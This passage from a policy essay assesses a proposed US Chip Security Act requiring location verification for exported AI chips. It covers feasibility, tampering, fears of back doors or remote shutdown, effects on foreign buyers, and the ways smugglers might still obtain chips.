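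The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, accuses the industry of circular reasoning because trade groups want proof at global scale before any deployment that could provide it. The Fund also argues that adding location would be easy because chips already send data about temperature and power use. This argument is weaker, since data centre operators have little reason to falsify temperature readings. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is better evidence that the basic method is feasible, though it does not show that the method works against a determined smuggler.

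To make false answers harder, Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a particular site and placing more landmark servers near high-risk countries. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, since preventing it entirely is unrealistic. That standard seems reasonable for resellers and front companies. A government with its own engineers could probably defeat more of the checks, so investigators would still need to visit some sites.

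Buyers also worry about who else could use the mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features could add new weaknesses to systems that depend on the chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States a back door, which Nvidia denies.

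A signed reply to a random number gives the landmark server no control over the chip and no access to the customer's data. Infobae notes that the Act would not allow anyone to switch off a diverted chip either. The fear of remote control is still reasonable, because related proposals include it. The leases in the 5G design stop a chip from computing when checks fail, and Foster plans a bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they connect. A foreign buyer who accepts location checks today might expect a remote switch later.

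That could drive some customers to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a commentary by a congressman who voted for strict export rules on satellites in 1998, says those rules encouraged foreign companies to sell satellites without American parts. It also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. But Beijing has its own reasons to favour Huawei, so those sales are weak evidence of whether a Malaysian data centre would give up Nvidia chips over a location check. Because Nvidia already plans to require its tool at some foreign cloud companies, the Act would add less of a burden on those customers than the commentary implies.

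### Where diversion could move next

If location checks worked, smugglers would gain nothing by moving from air to sea, but they would have a reason to seek chips without the mechanism. Used A100s and H100s are an obvious source, and some Chinese buyers were already settling for old A100 servers in 2026. Smugglers could also use the year before the requirement begins to stock up on new chips that lack the mechanism.

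Sales inside the United States are another gap, because the Act applies only when chips are exported or move abroad. Alan Hsu bought chips through a Texas company. A smuggler who hides an export from the government will not request a security mechanism. Nvidia could close much of this gap by putting the mechanism in every chip it sells, including those for American customers.

A Chinese laboratory could also rent chips that stay in an approved data centre, where they would pass every location check.

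Prices in transit countries could show whether smugglers were looking for chips without location software. If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur began paying more for an H100 without the software than for an otherwise identical one with it, the checks would probably be making smuggling more expensive.
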